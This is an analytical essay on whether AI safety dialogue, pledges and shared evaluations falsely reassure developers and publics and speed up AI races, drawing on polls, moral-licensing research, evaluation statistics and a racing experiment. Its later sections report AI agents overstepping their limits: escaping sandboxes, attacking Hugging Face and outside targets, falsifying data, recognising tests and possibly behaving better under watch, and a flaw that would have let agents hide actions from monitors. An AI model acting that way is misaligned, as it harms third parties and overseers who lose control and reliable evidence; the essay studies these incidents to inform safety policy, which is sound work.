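So far the reassured party and the racing party have been the same, but they can differ. The engineers who train a system know what it did in last week's tests, and a country's intelligence services have their own sources on the rival, so neither learns much from a communiqué. Legislators, investors, employees and the public know far less, and they can sometimes slow a programme down.

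A legislature might be considering a bill that would make developers wait six months for outside testing before each release. A summit then produces a joint safety statement signed by every major developer and by the rival government. Some members conclude that the problem is being handled and lose interest in the bill, which fails to pass. The developers always wanted to go faster, and they now release their next systems six months earlier than the bill would have allowed, even though the summit did not change their own estimate of the danger.

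Most of the objections above don't apply to this version. It doesn't require a government to trust its rival, and it works even for leaders who would race whatever the danger, as long as somebody else was holding them back. Sensible people can also be reassured this way. A voter has little to gain from studying evaluation reports, and may reasonably assume that two governments that agree on so little had a reason to sign the statement.

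The best evidence that rivals might believe false reassurance is from research on environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules, responded when companies restrained themselves voluntarily. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much harsher government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

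That last finding is a problem for safety dialogue, which tries to bring in every serious competitor. If only one laboratory makes a pledge, the others remain a reason to legislate, but that reason disappears once they all pledge. Malhotra and colleagues regard voluntary programmes as a political strategy open to firms, so a developer could deliberately use a pledge to reduce demand for regulation while hiding from everyone else that it is still racing. However, their experiments measured only demand for regulation, and a company that faces less of that demand doesn't necessarily pollute more.

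### Do AI commitments calm the public?

People who trust AI companies more are less inclined to support restrictions on AI, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. The survey asked about policies to slow AI development and ban some advanced kinds of AI. If safety commitments raised trust in the companies, support for such policies might fall. But this is a correlation, and people who dislike regulation in general may already trust companies more.

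Polls taken around the time seven American companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023 give some evidence of how people respond to such reassurance. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey of 1,001 people, carried out on 18–21 July as the news came out, in which 72% wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. Without matching polls from before and after the announcement, these figures can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, published the following month, found that most Americans supported the commitments, but many still did not trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. Some people evidently approved of the promises without believing them.

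Americans were still reluctant to leave safety to the industry three years later. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but the answers are consistent with the public already discounting cheap talk from companies, as the theory predicts.

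In the same AI Policy Institute poll, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre built under mandatory safety standards. Less opposition to data centres would help developers build faster. But voters who drop their demand for a ban because they are offered enforceable rules have not been falsely reassured. The poll also compared two differently worded choices, which does not directly measure how people react to news.

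An agreement between governments might reassure people more than a company's promise does. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey experiment to ask people in seven countries to compare regulatory approaches that differed in several features at once. People preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies, and international approaches to national ones. A joint statement by two governments has both features, at least on the surface. Nobody seems to have shown a random half of a sample news of a Chinese-American safety agreement and then asked everyone how worried they are and what rules they want.

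Whether public relief would be false depends partly on how well the signatories keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained system, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may do more than they disclose, but anyone who assumed the signatories were complying would have been wrong about roughly half of what they promised.

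Even a large change in opinion might not alter the pace of development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cautions that rising concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy, and the same is presumably true of falling concern. In a country where the public already had no influence over AI, development wouldn't speed up because the public became less worried.

### The clear-conscience version

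Moral licensing, or feeling freer to behave badly after doing something good, doesn't require any audience to hold a false belief about danger. In Monin and Miller's original 2001 experiment, people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Psychologists later reported similar effects for green shopping, charity and cheating.

In 2015 Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 such studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group would behave worse than one from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing did nothing. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which often means that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. When Kuper and Bott corrected for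 this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, one method gave an effect of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, and another gave 0.18. They suspected that the true effect lay between the two.

Experiments from this literature replicated poorly when Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of them online with samples two and a half times the original size. They compared 25 findings.

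| | Licensing | Consistency (good behaviour leads to more) | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 73% | 4% | 24% |
| Replications | 8% | 20% | 72% |

The online setting may explain part of this. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and, after correcting for publication bias, found an effect of 0.51 when other people were watching and −0.01 when nobody was. The paper concludes that licensing has to do with reputation. People who have shown others that they are good can get away with a small lapse, but a person alone at a computer has no such reputation to rely on. The analysis compares different experiments, so something other than being watched could account for the gap.

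Governments and companies sign safety statements in public, where moral licensing looks strongest, meaning that people behave worse after a good deed. Donnelly and colleagues mention research in which good deeds that required no sacrifice led to licensing, while those that required sacrifice led people to keep behaving well, though they stress that nobody understands the pattern well. If the pattern holds here, a communiqué that requires no sacrifice is more likely to lead to licensing than a shared evaluation for which participants give up time and secrets.

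But the licensing effect is too small and uncertain to add much to the case against dialogue. The experiments measured individuals making minor choices soon after a good deed. A company decides over months how fast to train its next system, and money and competitors influence that decision far more than anyone's sense of having been good. If licensing depends on reputation, as Rotella and colleagues think, it would matter mainly because a company that has signed expects critics to forgive more, and how much it could get away with would depend on those critics.

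## How much danger can a shared evaluation rule out?

A developer is more likely to see permission to go ahead in a passed test than in a communiqué or a hotline. How much confidence a pass deserves depends on what the testers looked for, how often they looked, and how many dangerous systems they would have missed. Testers have published a fair amount about what they look for and how often, but very little about how many dangerous systems they would miss.

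### What the testers examined

Governments test AI systems together mainly through a network of public institutes formed in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute. China is not a member, so the network's tests can't show what would happen if the two main rivals, China and the United States, tested each other's systems.

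*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an early exercise that looked at how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The Singapore-led part gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and others were innocent requests with a trap in them, such as posting tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

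Those figures count incompetence as well as unsafe behavior, because an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools well enough to finish a harmless task. In English this happened about 30% of the time. Seah and colleagues don't name the models, the tools were simulated, and each model did the tasks once per language. The United States is not listed as a participant. The aim was to learn how to test agents, so nobody could sensibly treat the result as clearance for a product. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart have since jointly evaluated how agents leak data in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them.

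In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, which is the nearest thing to a test between rivals. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested whether four OpenAI models would flatter users, help with misuse, leak evidence of wrongdoing, protect themselves or evade oversight. They found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all of them, including Anthropic's own, behaved worryingly in some simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to build bombs or plan terrorist attacks, usually after a simple request.

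OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. Both models did well at choosing which instructions to follow when instructions conflicted, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. When tested on how often they invent facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which kept false statements down but made them less useful. In the scheming tests, Sonnet 4 was among the best models, while Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than without it.

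The shared evaluation left out a good deal. Anthropic did not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's testing tools weren't compatible with the model, and it could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company tested the finished products with their additional filters. Every model tested was already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the two reports appeared in August. The evaluation therefore did not cover the systems still in development, which matter most in a race.

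Government institutes sometimes test models before release. UK AISI and its American counterpart did this jointly for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, both tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that Apollo had three days and that UK AISI covered only a narrow range of unwanted behaviour.

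In July 2026 the British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release. CAISI (2026), the American institute, calls the assessment preliminary. It covered only cyberattacks and found K3 well behind the best American models. It also found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks.

### What a clean record is worth

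Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without a failure. It is tempting to conclude that it hardly ever fails. But a system that fails once in every 100 trials would get through 300 of them cleanly about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049. Statisticians usually treat 5% as the borderline. The highest failure rate *p* that they can't yet exclude after *n* clean trials is the one for which

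(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 156 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A failure rate of 1% would be very high for a widely used system. At a million tasks a day, it means 10,000 failures a day. Whether that matters depends on the kind of failure. If a single failure could start a catastrophe, even a rate of one in a million might be too high, and ruling out that rate would take about three million trials without a failure.

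The Kimi K3 tests show how easily a small sample can mislead. On 41 tasks that asked for a working exploit of a known software flaw, K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. By the table, 0 successes in 41 tasks is still compatible with a success rate of 7%. The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the attack once. If its true success rate is 10%, the institutes had about a 35% chance of seeing no completed attack in ten attempts.

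The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If 300 trials consist of 10 situations repeated 30 times each, and the situation largely determines what the model does, the testers effectively have about 10 trials. The table then gives 26% instead of 1%. Apollo's largest result for Astra has this limitation. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. Running this one task so many times gives a very precise estimate for it, but very little information about other tasks.

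UK AISI's test of Astra shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on the details of the situation. The test simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. A summary might give either figure as the rate at which Astra breaks the rules.

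### When two testers agree

A second tester should make a pass more convincing. How much more depends on whether it would miss the same things as the first.

If 20 of 100 AI systems are dangerous, and a test passes all the safe ones and half of the dangerous ones, then 80 safe and 10 dangerous systems pass. A system that passes has a 10 in 90 chance of being dangerous. The table shows how a second pass changes this chance.

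| Evidence | Safe systems left | Dangerous systems left | Chance that one of them is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| One pass | 80 | 10 | 11.1% |
| Two passes, independent testers | 80 | 5 | 5.9% |
| Two passes, mostly shared blind spot (second tester misses 8 of the 10) | 80 | 8 | 9.1% |
| Two passes, identical blind spot | 80 | 10 | 11.1% |

An official who assumes that the testers are independent when they share a blind spot will put the chance of danger at 5.9% when it should be 11.1%. The official is falsely reassured even if nobody lies or hides results. Adding testers makes the error worse, because five independent passes would lower the chance to about 0.8%, but five passes from testers with an identical blind spot still leave it at 11.1%. A long list of countries on the cover of a report may therefore reassure people more than it should.

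Testers can share blind spots for several ordinary reasons. In the network's exercise on agents, Singapore ran the main tests and the other participants mostly translated tasks and scored answers in their own languages, so the nine signatories did not run nine separate tests. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, but the other tasks came from public collections. Every participant would have missed a danger that those collections don't cover.

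Testers often use one AI model to judge another because people can't read thousands of transcripts, and these judges can be a shared weakness too. Seah and colleagues compared two AI judges with human reviewers and found that they disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. One task was to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. In Anthropic's main test of OpenAI's models, a version of Claude invented the situations and held the conversations, and Claude also scored them, so anything Claude tends to overlook could have been missed at every stage.

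Cooperation may add to the problem. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that more standardisation would make future rounds easier, and the international network is working towards common best practice. Common methods make results comparable and keep testers from repeating each other's mistakes, but they also make testers more alike, which lowers the value of a second opinion.

The best recent argument for a second tester comes from a case where the second tester used a different kind of test. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that placed an easier but forbidden target beside very hard hacking problems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. UK AISI designed its own scenario, in which Astra went after forbidden targets in 12% of runs. The two tests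 differ too much for a direct comparison, but OpenAI's result alone would have suggested that the problem was gone.

### When the model recognises the test

Two testers, however different, will share a blind spot if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better because of it. This is now a realistic possibility. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was probably being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, the rate was 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only explicit mentions.

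If a model recognises half of 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 150 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves possible rises from 1% to 2%. If it recognises all of them, a clean record provides no evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Apollo took roughly this view of its own work, and did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

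In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it noticed the tests more often, but OpenAI can't exclude cases where a model noticed a test and didn't write that down.

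An evaluation can also overstate the danger, because a model may misbehave when it thinks that nothing is real. Seah and colleagues saw agents carry out harmful tasks while warning against doing so in the real world. UK AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra attacks forbidden targets mainly when it concludes that they are simulated. If so, the 12% overstates the danger. But UK AISI also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then overstepped their limits.

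Some tests are also too limited for the newest models. METR, an American research group, estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It says recent estimates are not robust, and its tasks are now too short to show where the newest models begin to fail. UK AISI found that raising evaluators' limits on computing power changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers stopped it early. Successes also need checking, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

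### Tests also raise the alarm

One clear failure in a shared evaluation proves that a system can do something dangerous, while hundreds of passes only put an upper limit on how often it does. People who read the results carefully therefore have more reason to be alarmed by a failure than reassured by passes, so shared evaluations may create less false comfort than the discussion so far suggests.

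Evaluation results in 2026 were often frightening. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The testing company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. After its own investigation, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules, which meant stronger safeguards during development and before deployment.

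UK AISI made one alarming discovery by accident, when a test went wrong. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what they can do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical paper on one set of tests, run between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 opened an account on the software-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a real project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed and the institute knows of no real harm. Nobody had set out to test whether an agent would do this, and the test came close to causing harm.

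These cases weaken the first step of the argument against dialogue, which requires perceived risk to fall. They don't refute it, because people can be alarmed by one model and reassured about the next. Much of the alarm also came from institutes and companies testing systems made by friendly or domestic developers rather than rivals.

Test results can also make officials more worried about the competition without making them more worried about the technology. UK AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed models. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An American official could see this as a reason to control dangerous capabilities before they spread, or as a reason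 to develop AI faster.

### "No evidence of danger" or "evidence of no danger"

A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous system would have failed. If, as before, 20 in 100 systems are dangerous and the test passes every safe one, a pass can justify very different conclusions depending on how many of the dangerous systems also pass.

| Share of dangerous systems that the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass |
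|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

In the first case a pass means little more than that nobody has found a danger yet, while in the last it is good evidence that the system is safe. Someone who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which case applies, and the testers may not know it either. Bowman and colleagues write that they are uncertain about both precision and recall, where recall is the share of real problems that a test catches. One way to measure recall is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether testers find it. UK AISI used this type of exercise, which it calls an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform.

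People who run a test usually interpret the results cautiously. OpenAI writes that seeing no attacks on the test's forbidden target does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world. It expanded this part of the safety document on 9 September, six days after the model's release. Yet in the same document, OpenAI cites Astra's better alignment results as a reason for confidence in releasing it, even though the model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than before. OpenAI also relied on monitoring and other safeguards, so it did not treat clean tests as proof of safety, but the results still counted towards the decision to release Astra. Many of them compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model can be much safer than its predecessor without being safe enough, especially if it is also more capable.

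The caveats probably matter less to people further from the laboratory. The UK government says it publishes its institute's evidence partly to "build trust" and to give the public visible proof of its commitment to responsible AI. That aim is reasonable, but it encourages people to assume that a model is safe because an official body tested it. A rival government has the opposite inclination and may dismiss a pass from a foreign tester while taking any failure seriously. The people who already want to go ahead set the pace of the race, and they are the most likely to treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

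## Does fear of catastrophe slow AI development in practice?

False reassurance can speed up AI development only if fear was slowing it down. The best evidence that fear can slow it comes from OpenAI, which twice halted some of its training in the summer and autumn of 2026. Both times the company resumed after adding safeguards, a small-scale example of what happens when a developer's confidence returns.

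### What OpenAI halted

The problems began during tests of how well AI agents could hack. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet found ways to reach it and shared them on a message board they had improvised. By 4 July they had destabilised an internal server and caused an outage. According to OpenAI, the security team blocked one route to higher access rights, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. On 11 July the agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

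OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from working in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed some code to run under tighter limits and reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 7 August it concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability and delayed parts of its development, although Astra had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that the company still meant to release Astra eventually.

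The first training pause became public on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing a task well. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

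In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

| What OpenAI halted | How long | What came before the restart |
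|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, after the July outage | A few days | Blocked route, removed credentials |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| Largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attempted break-outs, software fixes, no internet access |
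| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | No restart announced by mid-November |

By December 2026, OpenAI had resumed the training it had stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

### Confidence as permission to continue

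In a post quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." The November statement similarly says that the new requirements slow releases but give the company greater confidence to move forward.

This is the third step of the argument against dialogue, and the people who set the pace describe it approvingly. If OpenAI sets its speed by how confident it is, mistaken confidence will make it go too fast. The restarts show whether that happened.

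OpenAI let the tests restart in July after fixing the weaknesses it knew about, but within a week of the outage the agents were attacking another company. The fixes didn't justify resuming the tests.

The August restart is harder to judge. OpenAI says it restarted the large run only after new requirements were in place. By then it had isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes.

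Less than a month later, the research model got onto the internet. It may not have been part of the run that OpenAI had restarted, and the company says it contained the incident. But Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some services, such as logging and authentication, connected to the internet, and that its own test agents later found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. The August safeguards probably made training safer, but by less than OpenAI believed when it restarted.

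Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. That rule gives better grounds for confidence than another round of patches, because it removes the connections that had kept failing.

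Outsiders could confirm only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

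OpenAI also seems to have gone without some safeguards because it trusted another. It ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face without their usual guardrails because it expected the sandbox to contain them. This resembles risk compensation, although testers also need to remove guardrails to see what a model can do without them. The attack came from an evaluation, while OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work.

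This reassurance came from OpenAI's own engineers, not from dialogue with a rival, and they were wrong at least once even though they could inspect the systems. A shared evaluation could have the same effect if OpenAI treated it as grounds for going ahead, and the company is moving towards rules that would give such evidence a formal role. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the October restart, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries. If such a document included a misread test result, it could help persuade a developer to start a run it would otherwise have delayed.

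### How much did fear slow OpenAI down?

The two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days. Without them, OpenAI would have had about 7% more days for the affected training that year. This figure is rough because the pauses covered different work and the largest run waited longer than two weeks. Fear also led OpenAI to divert computing power to safety work. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

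A company that lost all its fear could therefore go somewhat faster, but these numbers aren't evidence that it would double its speed. They may understate the effect of future fears, since a more serious incident could cause a months-long pause. They also leave out any project OpenAI never started because it seemed too dangerous.

Fear of catastrophe may not have been the only reason for the pauses. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, which exposed OpenAI to legal claims and embarrassment as well as physical danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the leading laboratories after their models escaped during testing. Engineers also had to rebuild systems that didn't work. If OpenAI paused mainly for these reasons, persuading it that AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe would not have shortened the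 pauses by much.

Either way, the company stopped after discoveries about its own systems. Its engineers would have learned nothing about the hole in their network from a vague statement signed with a foreign government, so it is hard to see how one could have led the company to restart sooner.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy and rolled back its promise to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic began its explanation, part of which Axios quoted in August, with what would happen if a single developer paused to put safety measures in place. Semafor reported that the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

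Anthropic's revised policy is evidence against the premise that fear of catastrophe sets the pace of AI development. When a rival is close behind, the policy lets Anthropic continue even if it considers its safeguards inadequate. Lowering its estimate of the danger would then change little, because the danger no longer triggers a pause. If Anthropic has a large lead, the danger affects its decision again, and reassurance could matter more.

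A company can also defend this change with the familiar argument that if careful developers slow down alone, careless ones will take the lead. That argument depends on what the company believes its rivals would do, so credible evidence that others would stop too should make Anthropic more willing to pause. Dialogue could provide that evidence.

The change altered a promise about future behaviour. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of what a company does when something has gone wrong, and it paused without knowing whether its competitors would do the same. Business Standard notes that Anthropic and other rivals have also disclosed incidents in which their models attacked outside systems or took actions nobody had approved, so they had reason to worry too.

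### A race with the danger under control

Company decisions can't show what would have happened if the danger had been lower and everything else had stayed the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to showing this. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants, asked each to play a company in a technology race, and varied how dangerous it was to go fast.

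In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

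The danger fell only on a player who won or tied. That player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, with probability

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% chance of losing everything. Players could see both sides' previous moves, progress and accumulated risk.

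The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for players who never change their choice.

| Player's choice against rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In the 10% group, a selfish player should always choose Unsafe if these are the only options. In the 90% group, two players who choose Unsafe every time are far worse off than two who stay safe. People who cared mainly about the danger should have behaved very differently in the two groups.

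The groups behaved only slightly differently. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, after people's behaviour departed from what their original model had predicted. That group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others, though the difference only just met the usual standard for significance. One caption in the paper states the opposite, but in both the group averages and the model's predictions, people took more risks when the danger was low.

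An Unsafe choice moves a player half a step further than a Safe one, so these shares imply average speeds of 1.32 steps a round in the 10% group and 1.28 in the 90% group. A ninefold cut in the maximum danger made people go about 3% faster. If a typical player won, the risk of a setback was about 6% in the 10% group and 51% in the 90% group, so people kept nearly all of the added safety.

The same figures allow a rough extrapolation to false reassurance, although the experiment did not deceive anyone about the risk. Suppose players in a 90% race had believed that the maximum was 10%, and had chosen Unsafe 64% of the time. The average risk for a winner would have been about 58% instead of 51%, so most of the danger would have existed without the mistake.

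#### The rival's last move

The other player's previous choice mattered more. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. In the same analysis, the odds were about 17% lower in the 90% group than in the 10% group, a difference indistinguishable from no effect. People who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

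The title makes a stronger claim about falling behind than the evidence supports. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, each step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the rival's previous move raised the estimated odds by about a third, but this effect narrowly missed significance. The general finding that people reacted to the state of the race is more convincing than any single estimate.

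These results were also exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed. A player's move depends on the whole history of the race, so the analysis can't prove that one Unsafe choice caused the next.

The rules may partly explain the weak response to danger. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. In the 90% group, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised average earnings from 59 points to about 99, so even a cautious player had a good reason to make it.

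The experiment differs from AI development most in who bears the danger. A player who lost the race was safe from any setback, but a company that loses a real race could still be harmed by the winner's system. Players who shared the danger might have tried harder to keep each other safe, or they might have seen less point in being careful alone. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how players would have behaved without one.

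### Who would speed up if reassured?

Developers respond to danger when it appears in their own systems and they can see what has gone wrong. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of this than any public warning. An evaluation that seemed to show those systems were safe could therefore shorten a pause.

Rivals affect a developer's pace most when they are close. Anthropic says so almost directly in its revised pledge, and the experiment suggests the same. A developer in a tight race may already be going about as fast as it can, so calming its fears would add little speed. One with a comfortable lead has more room to slow down out of fear, and so more room to speed up when reassured. False reassurance would then weaken restraint most in whoever is ahead.

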